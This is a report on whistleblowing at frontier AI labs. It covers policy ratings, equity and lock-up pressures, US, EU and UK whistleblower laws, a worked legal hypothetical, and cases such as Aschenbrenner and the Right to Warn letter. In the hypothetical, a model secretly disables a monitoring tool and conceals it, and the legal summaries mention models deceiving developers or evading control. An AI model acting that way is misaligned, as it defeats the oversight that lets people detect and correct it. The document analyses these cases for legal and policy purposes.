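| Anthropic | Public for breaches of its safety framework | May not block safety concerns | Criticism protected; confidential details probably not | Listed in November 2026 |
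| Google DeepMind | Internal | Unclear | Limited by contract, though Google reports broad exceptions | Shares in Alphabet, long listed |
| Meta | Internal, with a public summary | Enforced against at least one former director | Unclear | Long listed |
| xAI | Internal | Unknown | No known protection | Owner, SpaceX, listed in 2026 |

### What the outside ratings measure

AIWI's *AI Companies*, a public appeal for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, rates companies on whether outsiders can see how their whistleblowing systems work. A company at Level 0 has disclosed little more than that a policy exists. Level 1 requires a public policy, and Level 2 also requires published evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports and how many of the people who made them later left the company. AIWI counted OpenAI and Anthropic as having published their policies by December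 2025, and no frontier lab had reached Level 2.

This rating measures transparency, so a company could publish a policy with no real protection and still score well, as AIWI itself notes. AIWI separately reviewed the content of OpenAI's 2026 policy and found that OpenAI had at least partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 AIWI considered critical. But it found no appeals process and no way to tell how independent the Compliance team is from executives.

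The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scores the quality of each policy on 29 points, such as anonymous reporting and protection against retaliation. Seven outside experts then grade each company's governance as a whole, taking into account its legal structure and its record with whistleblowers.

| Rating | What it measures | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
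| AIWI, policy public | Whether outsiders can read the rules | In part | Yes | No | No | No |
| Future of Life Institute, policy quality out of 10 | Written rules and the company's own answers | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Future of Life Institute, NDA exceptions out of 10 | A clear statement that agreements can't block safety whistleblowing | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Future of Life Institute, governance grade | Experts' view of structure, policies and record | B | C | C− | D+ | F |

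The institute gave zero points wherever it had no information, so a low policy score can mean that a company disclosed little. Outsiders know of few protections at xAI, which scored 1.0, but it may have others.

The small gaps between the top three companies mean little. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, even though OpenAI's policy describes this as a feature of the Integrity Line. The overall score is the average of five categories, and full marks on this point would raise OpenAI's from 5.4 to about 5.6, level with Google's.

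The scores may also favour companies that keep their policies private. In the 2025 survey, Google and Anthropic both answered that they broadly protect people who disclose concerns outside the company. In the 2026 index, Google received 10 out of 10 for protecting disclosures to the media, while Anthropic received zero. The institute lists its source as the company survey for Google and the published policy for Anthropic. The most likely explanation is that the institute accepted Google's answer without checking it, but could check Anthropic's document and found no such protection.

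These ratings don't show what happens to people who report a concern. The institute lists known disputes, such as a UK tribunal claim by a DeepMind engineer who alleges that Google dismissed him for protesting against its military AI work. Google denies the allegation. But the institute doesn't list reports that a company handled privately, whether well or badly. The evidence stops on 3 June 2026, before the safety firings at OpenAI that Nolan wrote about.

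In AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders, many didn't know about or understand their company's reporting system, and one expected that using it would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". People who agree to talk to a whistleblower group may be unusually distrustful, so the interviews can't show how common such fears are. But the fears have some basis. AIWI cites SEC figures showing that 95% of people in documented retaliation cases had first reported internally, though the SEC's cases mostly concern financial misconduct. A high figure is to be expected, because most whistleblowers start inside the company and an employer can't easily punish someone it doesn't know about, but it still means that a good internal channel can expose the people who use it.

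### How pay discourages disclosure without a clawback

Speaking out can cost employees money even if the lab leaves their vested equity alone. Most US employees work "at will", meaning their employer can dismiss them at any time for any reason the law doesn't forbid, and dismissal normally ends vesting. Transformer notes that OpenAI staff who leak information could lose lucrative future payouts this way.

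Suppose a researcher receives shares worth $4 million on the schedule OpenAI used in 2023, with a quarter vesting after a year and the rest monthly over the next three. If the company dismisses them after 11 months, they lose all $4 million. After 18 months they lose $2.5 million, and after three years $1 million. The pressure from a single grant falls over time, but companies often award new ones, so long-serving staff usually still have unvested shares to lose.

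Unlike OpenAI's old threat, the threat of losing unvested shares gives a company no leverage over researchers who have already left. It mainly discourages current employees from disclosing what they know, and they have the most recent information about a lab's progress. By the time this pressure on a researcher ends, their information has begun to go out of date.

Former staff face more pressure from limits on selling their shares, especially at OpenAI, which still runs its own tender offers. The company's whistleblowing policy forbids retaliation in broad terms but doesn't mention access to those sales. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 and 2026 surveys, none of the labs chose the answer stating that they had a written policy never to enforce silence clauses against safety disclosures, whether by withholding equity or by going to court.

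In the UK, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, employers can also delay a researcher's next job. During garden leave, a paid notice period, someone who has resigned is kept away from work and can't join a competitor. They are still an employee, so they owe the company loyalty and could lose their remaining pay if they spoke to a journalist. A non-compete clause bars them from working for rivals for a time after the job ends. British courts enforce these clauses only as far as they reasonably protect the business, while California enforces almost none of them.

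A non-compete doesn't forbid a researcher to speak, but it bars them from the companies most likely to hire them, which makes them more dependent on savings and on the former employer's goodwill. Garden leave affects warnings more directly. A lab can train and release a new model during a six-month leave, so an insider who waits for the leave to end may have little left to reveal.

### What Anthropic's listing changes for its staff

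Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held a combined $232 billion in equity when the company went public in November 2026, according to reports cited in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). That averages about $44 million each, but the typical holding is likely much lower because early employees probably hold far more than recent recruits.

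The main change is that Anthropic no longer decides when its former staff can sell their vested shares. MarketWatch lists the releases that follow the first-day sales as up to 303 million shares on both 15 December and 5 January, then 353 million on both 19 January and 2 February. About 1.7 billion more will be released after Anthropic reports its 2026 results, with further releases over the next year. These totals include shares held by outside investors, so they don't show how much staff can sell on each date.

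A typical IPO lock-up lasts 180 days, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Anthropic's staff can sell some shares sooner but must wait longer for others. Until the last release, someone who wants to criticise the company still has money tied up in it, although the release dates don't depend on whether a shareholder criticises the company.

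Employees still face two other pressures to stay quiet. If they lose their jobs, they lose their unvested shares, which are now easier to value because they have a market price. They may also worry that a public warning would lower that price. A 10% drop would cost the average holder $4.4 million on paper, and colleagues would lose money too, which might make whoever gave the warning very unpopular.

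That second pressure may be weaker than it looks. Anthropic's shares fell about 21% within days, from an opening price of $111.50 to a close of $88.30 on 20 November, without any whistleblower. Employees can also protect themselves by selling once the rules allow it. News of a capability jump might not lower the price, since investors might welcome evidence of a much stronger model. They would be more likely to sell if they learned that the model was unsafe or that regulators might block its release.

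The listing also creates a new difficulty for the best-informed staff. US law generally forbids employees to trade on important information that the market doesn't have, and an unannounced capability jump could well count. Researchers who know about one may have to wait to sell until Anthropic announces it, even if their shares are out of lock-up. The company therefore still has some influence over when they sell, because it decides when to tell the public.

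## What may an insider lawfully disclose about progress toward AGI, and to whom?

An insider who thinks the lab should tell the public sooner needs a law that overrides the confidentiality agreement. Several laws do this in particular circumstances, but nearly all of them protect people who report lawbreaking, and building AGI is not illegal.

### The legal default

US courts generally enforce confidentiality agreements. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal think tank LawAI, explains that American law lets adults sign away almost any right, unless the contract would violate an important public policy. An insider who breaks the agreement is relying on a judge to find that it violates such a policy.

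Under trade-secret law, a company can also sue someone who wrongfully discloses a trade secret, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. The training method behind an unreleased model is a clear example of a trade secret because a competitor could copy it. A benchmark score is a weaker example because nobody can rebuild a model from its score, but the confidentiality agreement covers the score whether or not it is a trade secret.

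Whistleblower laws mainly stop employers from retaliating, for example by firing the person who made the report. No federal law does this for private-sector employees in general. Congress has passed separate laws for industries such as railroads and food processing, but not for AI. Some of these laws protect people who report dangerous conditions even when nobody has broken a rule. Courts in many states also forbid employers to fire someone for a reason that goes against a clear public policy, but it is hard to predict whether a court would apply that rule to a warning about an AI model.

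No US law requires a company to announce that AGI is close. Such a law would be difficult to write because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out, experts disagree about how to define and measure AGI. An insider who wants legal protection must therefore show that the lab broke some other rule or created a serious danger.

### Which laws make exceptions

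| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal trade-secret immunity | Any individual | A suspected violation of law | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | A possible breach of securities law | The SEC |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | A suspected breach of any law or regulation | Government agencies, managers, colleagues with power to investigate |
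| California SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | A danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act's rules | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees, some contractors | A suspected breach of law, or a danger to public health or safety | Managers and public bodies |
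| EU Whistleblower Directive and AI Act | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and others | A breach of EU law, including the AI Act | The company, public authorities and, in limited cases, the public |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and their subsidiaries, some contractors | Suspected shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress, managers |

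Under the trade-secret immunity, which dates from 2016, an insider who isn't sure whether the lab has broken the law can show a lawyer secret documents and get advice before contacting the government. But they must do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". Someone who shares a training method only because the model frightens them may not be protected. The immunity also applies only to trade-secret claims, so a lab could still try to sue for breach of contract.

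Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that a company violates SEC Rule 21F-17 by imposing an agreement that impedes reports to the SEC, even if it never silences anyone. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. The rule also covers private companies, so the 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements could rely on it.

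The rule is of limited use to AI researchers because the SEC polices the sale of securities. A jump in a model's capabilities concerns the agency only if the lab misled investors. A researcher could report that a lab had lied to investors about its models, but not simply that the models had become much better.

### California makes some public promises binding

Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, so its laws protect more of their researchers than any other state's. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code forbids employers in every industry to adopt policies that prevent employees from reporting lawbreaking. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the section doesn't cover contractors, whom labs often hire to test models for dangerous behaviour.

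For years, there were few AI-specific laws that a researcher could accuse a lab of breaking. That changed at the start of 2026, when the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect. It applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it.

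A promise in that framework is therefore a legal duty, and breaking it can cost the company up to $1 million per violation. The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Section 1102.5 lets any employee report a suspected breach of these rules to a government agency.

Under SB 53, a lab can stay silent about an unreleased model, but it can't lawfully publish a reassuring statement about catastrophic risk that its own test results contradict. This rule may be the most useful part of the law for someone who has seen a jump in a model's capabilities. LawAI notes that employees have legal protection for the first time when they correct such statements, but only if they do so by telling the authorities.

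SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger when the lab has broken no rule. The danger must be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

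- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A jump in a model's ability to do AI research isn't on the list. A researcher would have to argue that faster research creates a specific danger of one of these outcomes, and LawAI expects that kind of uncertainty to deter people. The definition also excludes some grave risks, such as a cyberattack directed by a human, however large, or a series of separate incidents that each killed 20 people.

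Only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" get this extra protection. These incidents include a stolen model causing damage and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. The description of eligible employees could cover anyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team, depending on how broadly it is read. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility.

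The people who train a model may be the first to notice a jump in its capabilities, but it isn't clear that the act protects them. Its definition of who is protected doesn't mention former employees, whose confidentiality agreements still bind them. Outside evaluators get no protection, although Bommasani and colleagues, whose work the legislature cited in the act, had recommended legal safe harbours for them.

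Under SB 53, a lab can't use a contract to stop an eligible employee from reporting to the recipients in the table, who don't include journalists. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) says the act prohibits agreements that stop employees from speaking publicly, but the prohibition in the act's text is narrower.

The act makes retaliation easier to prove. An eligible employee need only show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the report. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the lab's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so the employee's lawsuit is the greater risk to a lab.

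Federal law may not protect an eligible employee who reveals a trade secret to show the government that a model is dangerous, but doesn't suspect the lab of breaking any law. The federal trade-secret immunity wouldn't apply, because it requires a suspected violation. If the lab sued, the employee could argue that the lawsuit was illegal retaliation under SB 53, but it is unclear whether a court would agree.

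Even a fully protected report may never reach the public, because California exempts these reports from its public records law. The attorney general can share them with legislators, the governor and other agencies, but must strongly consider the risk to trade secrets. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary that anonymises and combines the details. LawAI says the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger if the company has broken no law.

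### New York and Europe cover more situations

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects whistleblowers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if they don't identify a broken law. LawAI notes that serious harm to even one person can qualify. Before going to a public body, the employee must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer.

Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as an exception among the states, but Illinois also protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger. Neither law is much help to a researcher who works in San Francisco.

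In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive protects a wider group, including relatives who might suffer retaliation. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extends the directive to people who report breaches of the Act. This protection is due to start in August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office also runs a reporting channel. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first in the world to specialise in AI.

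The directive also protects some people who go public, under the conditions that OpenAI's policy repeats for its European staff. If they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach, they are not liable for the disclosure itself, which is a stronger protection than any in the US laws above.

But the insider must reasonably believe that someone has broken, or is likely to break, EU law. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so hiding a dangerous model could be a breach. However, most of these duties concern models that a company has put on the EU market, so they may not cover an unreleased model that a lab uses only inside its Californian offices.

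Google DeepMind's London staff rely on British law, which since July 1999 has protected workers who report lawbreaking or dangers to health and safety. It also voids contract terms that would prevent a protected report. It can protect disclosures to the press too, but the conditions are much stricter than for reports to an employer or regulator.

### What a stock-market listing changes

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected shareholder fraud or breaches of SEC rules. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company went public. US staff of Google, Meta and xAI's owner, SpaceX, also have it, but OpenAI's will probably have to wait until the company lists.

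Congress extended the act to subsidiaries in 2010, which helps researchers at AI labs that belong to a larger corporate group. Gitau and colleagues report that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the act also covers employees of a listed company's contractors. It might therefore cover employees of an outside firm that Anthropic pays to test its models, though many evaluators work with labs through unpaid partnerships.

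A publicly traded lab publishes more formal statements than a private one, and some could turn out to be false. If it told investors that its unreleased models posed no significant new risk, a researcher with test results that showed otherwise could report possible fraud. The report would have to be about misleading investors, since Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't protect general warnings about AI.

A publicly listed lab doesn't have to announce every breakthrough. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence isn't fraud under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule. A company can be liable when an omission makes its other statements misleading. A lab could therefore keep quiet about a capability jump for some time, as long as the jump didn't make its statements misleading and no specific filing rule required disclosure.

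An SEC rule called Regulation FD also restricts what a listed company can tell investors and analysts privately. If its senior officials, or others who speak for it, deliberately give them important information that the market lacks, the company must tell the public at the same time.

The rule doesn't apply to a researcher who leaks in breach of their duties, and journalists aren't among the restricted recipients. It still gives the company a reason to limit who talks to outsiders about unreleased models. A researcher who tips off a friend about a jump in model capabilities also risks an insider-trading case if the friend buys shares.

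### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Senator Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would fill many of these gaps. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law in the development or use of AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or someone with authority inside the company.

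Federal employees have had a similar standard for decades, so courts know how to apply it. Sayidali and colleagues point out that judges haven't required a catastrophe before someone can speak up, which makes the test much easier to meet than SB 53's. But Bullock and Arnold expect that reports about highly speculative future harms would probably get no protection. A researcher who reported only that AGI was two years away would have a weak claim to protection, and would do better to show what an existing model could do and who might get hurt.

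Gitau and colleagues recommend deleting the phrase about failing to respond appropriately, because it would require a whistleblower to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The company could point to almost any response, even a cosmetic one, and argue that the law didn't apply.

A separate part of the bill covers security lapses that could let someone steal AI that matches or exceeds the current state of the art. An insider who has seen a capability jump could therefore report that the lab wasn't protecting the new model from foreign spies, without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

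The U.S. Senate bill would entitle a whistleblower to reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and other damages, including legal costs. The whistleblower would complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided the case within 180 days. An employer could not use a contract to remove any of these rights, or force the whistleblower into arbitration first.

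The bill's treatment of NDAs helps people only after they have spoken, and even an unenforceable contract can deter them from speaking. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to copy Rule 21F-17 and make it illegal to impose such a contract.

The bill has made little progress on its own. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reported that 22 groups had written in support of the bill to the chair of the Senate's health and labour committee, which must consider it first. In March 2026, the bill-tracking page *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on wtfvote.us still listed the bill's referral to that committee as the latest action.

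In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress passes every year, usually in December. An amendment to that bill has a better chance of becoming law than most bills on AI, though negotiators often drop amendments before the final vote. A draft of broader legislation, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections. None of these proposals had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about them on 20 August.

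### What advocates want to add on equity and public disclosure

The bill provides for double back pay but doesn't mention equity, and courts haven't settled whether back pay includes shares that an employee would have earned if the company had not fired them. In *Shah v. Skillz*, a California appeals court held that stock options are not wages. Gitau and colleagues think that the bill as written would probably let people recover vested equity, but they want it to state that back pay includes equity.

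Including equity in back pay could make a large difference. Gitau and colleagues cite a self-reported median of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, roughly half of it in equity. If an engineer on that pay were out of work for two years before winning a case, double back pay would be about $1.1 million on the cash half alone. With the equity included at its original value, it would be about $2.2 million, and more if the shares had risen.

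Sayidali and colleagues also want a sentence that expressly defines equity clawbacks as retaliation. This would matter most at a private company like OpenAI, where a court might consider the value of the shares too speculative. The sentence might not stop a company from excluding a critic from a tender offer, because exclusion delays a sale without cancelling any equity.

On public disclosure, Gitau and colleagues propose protecting an insider who goes to the press or the public in any of three situations:

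- They have already reported the problem, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable time.
- They reasonably believe that there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health.
- They reasonably believe that reporting through other channels would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or hidden evidence.

Classified information would stay off limits. Direct public disclosure has a precedent in government, although Gitau and colleagues describe it as unprecedented in US whistleblower law. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to remove marshals from certain flights. Private-sector employees have much less protection for such disclosures.

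The proposal on public disclosure would help an insider warn about a dangerous model. It wouldn't give them a right to announce that a lab was close to AGI, because they would still have to connect the announcement to a danger or a breach of law. Both pieces discuss the risk of silence more than the risk of leaks, which is unsurprising because Karl Koch, who co-wrote both, founded AIWI, which campaigns for stronger protections.

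### The trade-secret objection

AI companies have argued that whistleblower laws could expose their trade secrets. LawAI supports new protections but takes this concern seriously. If a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a lab could obtain a competitor's methods by hiring its staff, and companies would have less reason to pay for research. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

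The usual reply is that whistleblowers don't need the right to tell everyone. The proposed federal act would protect reports to the government and within the company, but not disclosures to competitors or the media. A regulator can investigate a dangerous model without publishing how the lab trained it. LawAI suggests that Congress could further reduce the risk of leaks by setting up a designated office experienced in handling sensitive information.

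This is a good reply when the insider reports in confidence to a well-run agency. It is weaker when hackers could break into the agency, or when the insider can report to any of the more than 500 members of Congress. The Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in debate, so a lab would have little recourse if one revealed a secret there.

The objection is much stronger against public disclosure. Once a newspaper prints a training method, nobody can make it secret again. But a law could protect public warnings about a danger while allowing a company to sue over technical details that weren't necessary to the warning. The European directive takes roughly this approach, since it protects only disclosures that the person making them reasonably believed were necessary.

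### A worked case

A hypothetical researcher is employed at a large private lab in San Francisco, where they train models but don't work on safety. The recent trend suggested that the lab's next model could complete AI research projects that take a skilled person about two days. Instead, it completes projects that would take three weeks.

Staff start using the model throughout the company. The lab's SB 53 framework contains a promise to assess any such model before extensive internal use, but five weeks later nobody has done the assessment. During ordinary work, the model also disables a monitoring tool and conceals what it has done. The researcher is considering five statements:

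- A personal forecast that AGI will arrive within a year.
- The model's score on an internal research benchmark.
- The training method that produced the jump.
- An account of how the model disabled the monitor.
- The fact that the lab broke its promise to assess the model.

The table shows the researcher's legal position under current law. "Protected" means the law forbids the lab from punishing them for the report, and "permitted" means only that they probably wouldn't break their contract by making it.

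| Statement | Board | Regulator | Outside evaluator | Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal forecast | Permitted | Permitted if it reveals no secrets | Permitted if it reveals no secrets | Permitted if it reveals no secrets |
| Benchmark score | Permitted | Protected only as evidence of a violation | Needs the lab's consent | Breach of contract |
| Training method | Permitted if internal access rules allow it | Only as evidence of a violation, in confidence | Needs the lab's consent | Breach of contract and probably of trade-secret law |
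| Safety incident | Protected if it shows a violation | Protected if the lab failed to report it to the state | Needs the lab's consent | Breach of contract |
| Broken commitment | Protected | Protected | Needs the lab's consent | Breach of contract if the evidence is confidential |

The researcher can share the forecast with anyone if it is a personal opinion and doesn't reveal the results behind it. They could not share a forecast prepared for the company's internal planning, because that document would be confidential. The lab could still fire them for giving an embarrassing interview, and no whistleblower law in the table of exceptions protects a prediction about AGI.

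The score is the best evidence of the jump, but it doesn't by itself show that the lab has done anything wrong. If the researcher sent it to the state attorney general with a note saying the public deserved to know, they would probably breach their contract and have no protection. They would be much safer if they included the score in a report about the missing assessment, to help show why the lab needed to do one.

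The training method is the riskiest thing to disclose, and the regulator probably doesn't need it. The trade-secret immunity could cover the method if it helped explain a suspected violation. Even then, the researcher would be wise to show it to a lawyer first and leave out unnecessary details.

Whether the researcher can safely report the incident depends on whether the lab has already reported it on time. SB 53 requires companies to tell the state about critical safety incidents, which include some cases of deception that hurt nobody. If the researcher has reasonable cause to believe that the lab missed the deadline, the right that all employees have to report lawbreaking protects them. If the lab filed on time, there may be no violation to report. The researcher might not know whether the lab filed, because these filings are confidential. LawAI suggests that this gives labs a reason to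 tell their staff when they have filed.

The broken commitment is the strongest basis for a report, because the lab made it in its SB 53 framework and was legally required to keep it. A promise in a blog post might not count, unless the post was also misleading about catastrophic risk. The researcher could tell a manager, the board or the attorney general. Large labs must also have an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, though that may be too slow if the model is improving this quickly.

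None of these laws lists outside evaluators among those who may receive reports from lab staff. If the lab has hired METR to examine the model, the researcher can answer its questions within the terms of that arrangement, but secretly sending METR the missing results would be a leak.

When talking to the press, the researcher can criticise the lab using information it has published. They can't reveal that the lab has been using an unassessed model for five weeks, because outsiders don't know the model exists.

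Different facts would change some of these answers. A contractor would not be protected by section 1102.5 or SB 53. If the lab were publicly listed and had told investors that it always kept its safety promises, the researcher could also report the missing assessment to the SEC. A member of the safety team could report the deception as a danger even if the lab had filed on time, provided the danger met SB 53's catastrophic threshold.

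If Congress passed the federal bill, the researcher could report the incident to a member of Congress as a danger to national security, even after leaving the lab, without proving that it might kill more than 50 people. They still couldn't give the benchmark score to a newspaper.

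## What have insiders who expected AGI soon disclosed, and what did it cost them?

Since 2024, several current and former lab employees have warned publicly that AGI could arrive within a few years, or that nobody is ready for it. They mostly shared forecasts and fears, which confidentiality agreements usually allow. A few also revealed a specific fact their company had not published. Some lost their jobs, and others gave up equity or resigned so they could speak.

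### Leopold Aschenbrenner and an AGI date

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to keep control of AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, reportedly for leaking, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. He said he had removed anything he considered sensitive and sent it to three outside researchers for feedback, which he described as normal practice at the time. By his account, when he asked what was confidential about it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought this timeline was already public, because OpenAI had announced its superalignment team in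 2023 with a four-year deadline.

He believed he was really fired over a memo in which he called OpenAI's security too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models and methods. He had sent the memo to board members after a serious security incident and received a formal warning for it. He claimed OpenAI told him the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again.

An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure, and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims, including those about its security. Aschenbrenner admits sharing the document, so the dispute is about whether it was confidential and whether OpenAI would have fired him for sharing it if he had never gone to the board. Outsiders can't judge that without seeing the document.

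If his account is accurate, OpenAI treated an expected AGI date as a secret. There is some logic to that, since a date in a planning document can show what the company is preparing for, rather than just what one employee thinks. But OpenAI's leaders were discussing AGI timelines in public, so rivals would have learned little from the line.

Aschenbrenner also refused to sign the exit agreement, though he estimated that he had close to $1 million in equity at stake. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page paper in which he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He based the forecast on trends in computing power and in the efficiency of training methods. He wrote that his sources were public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. The paper is therefore one of the most detailed AGI forecasts by a former insider, but contains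 no unpublished OpenAI results.

The dismissal doesn't seem to have damaged his career. He later founded an investment fund that managed more than $1.5 billion by 2025.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, the day Aschenbrenner's paper came out, 13 current and former lab employees published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reproduced in full. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind.

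Seven signatories gave their names. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left DeepMind. Neel Nanda, who worked at DeepMind and had previously worked at Anthropic, was the only named signatory still employed at a frontier lab. The four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, as did two former ones.

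The signers wrote that AI companies know a great deal about the capabilities and risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments, and none to tell the public. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", except to companies that might be ignoring those concerns. They also thought that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because many of the risks were not yet illegal. They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

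1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. To set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. To let current and former staff raise concerns with those bodies or the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
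4. Not to retaliate against anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Only the fourth principle would override a confidentiality agreement, and even then the signers accepted that people should avoid releasing secrets unnecessarily and should first use an anonymous process if an adequate one existed. OpenAI and Anthropic have since moved much closer to the first principle by dropping most of their non-disparagement terms, but neither company's published policies include the fourth.

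OpenAI replied that "rigorous debate is crucial" and that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. DeepMind did not immediately comment.

The letter disappointed some readers who wanted evidence. Platformer found only one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article. Kokotajlo said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at first, but the New York Times later reported that the company had withdrawn the denial and confirmed that an early test in India went ahead before a joint safety board had reviewed it.

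Kokotajlo's one specific claim, about a test from 2022, held up. The public learned from it that a safety process had failed, but learned nothing about what OpenAI was building in 2024.

Platformer suggested that the signers' agreements might explain why the letter seemed so thin. That is plausible for the OpenAI signers but can't be true of everyone. Nanda wrote on X that he had nothing in particular to warn about at his current or former employers, and had signed because he thought lab staff should have these protections. The signers also had a reason not to reveal secrets in the letter, since they wanted companies to trust them with a limited right to disclose and a leak would have made that harder.

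### William Saunders tells the Senate "three years"

William Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024 after three years there. That September he testified to a US Senate subcommittee that AGI could plausibly arrive "in as little as three years", which would mean September 2027.

Saunders explained the forecast with a public result. Five days before the hearing, OpenAI had announced o1, a model that works through problems at length before answering. Saunders had trained for years in school for an international programming contest, and he told the senators that o1 had done better than he had. OpenAI's models had gone from failing to qualify for that contest to winning a gold medal under relaxed rules. Saunders acknowledged that significant gaps remained before AGI.

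The contest result was already public, so his testimony gave the senators no new evidence of capability. The senators did learn how someone with three years inside OpenAI interpreted that evidence. His interpretation had some value because such a person has seen earlier forecasts succeed or fail inside the company, but the senators couldn't check how much his unpublished knowledge had influenced the date.

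He was more specific about security, saying that for long periods OpenAI had vulnerabilities that would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. This was a serious disclosure about a company that expected to build AGI, but it was fairly safe to make because he described past weaknesses without explaining how to exploit them.

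Saunders had already resigned from OpenAI when he testified, so the company couldn't fire him, and it is not publicly known to have taken legal action over his testimony. Punishing a witness for telling Congress about weak security would have looked terrible and might have been illegal.

### People who left in order to publish

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned in October 2024. In an essay explaining why, he wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that it was hard for him to publish on all the topics he considered important. He thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write several versions of the company's rules, but the constraints had "become too much" for him.

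Brundage was describing publication review, which restricts employees differently from a confidentiality agreement. A company can use publication review to delay or soften a paper that contains no secrets, simply because the author's name would appear beside the company's. Employees who leave are no longer subject to the review, but they must still protect confidential information.

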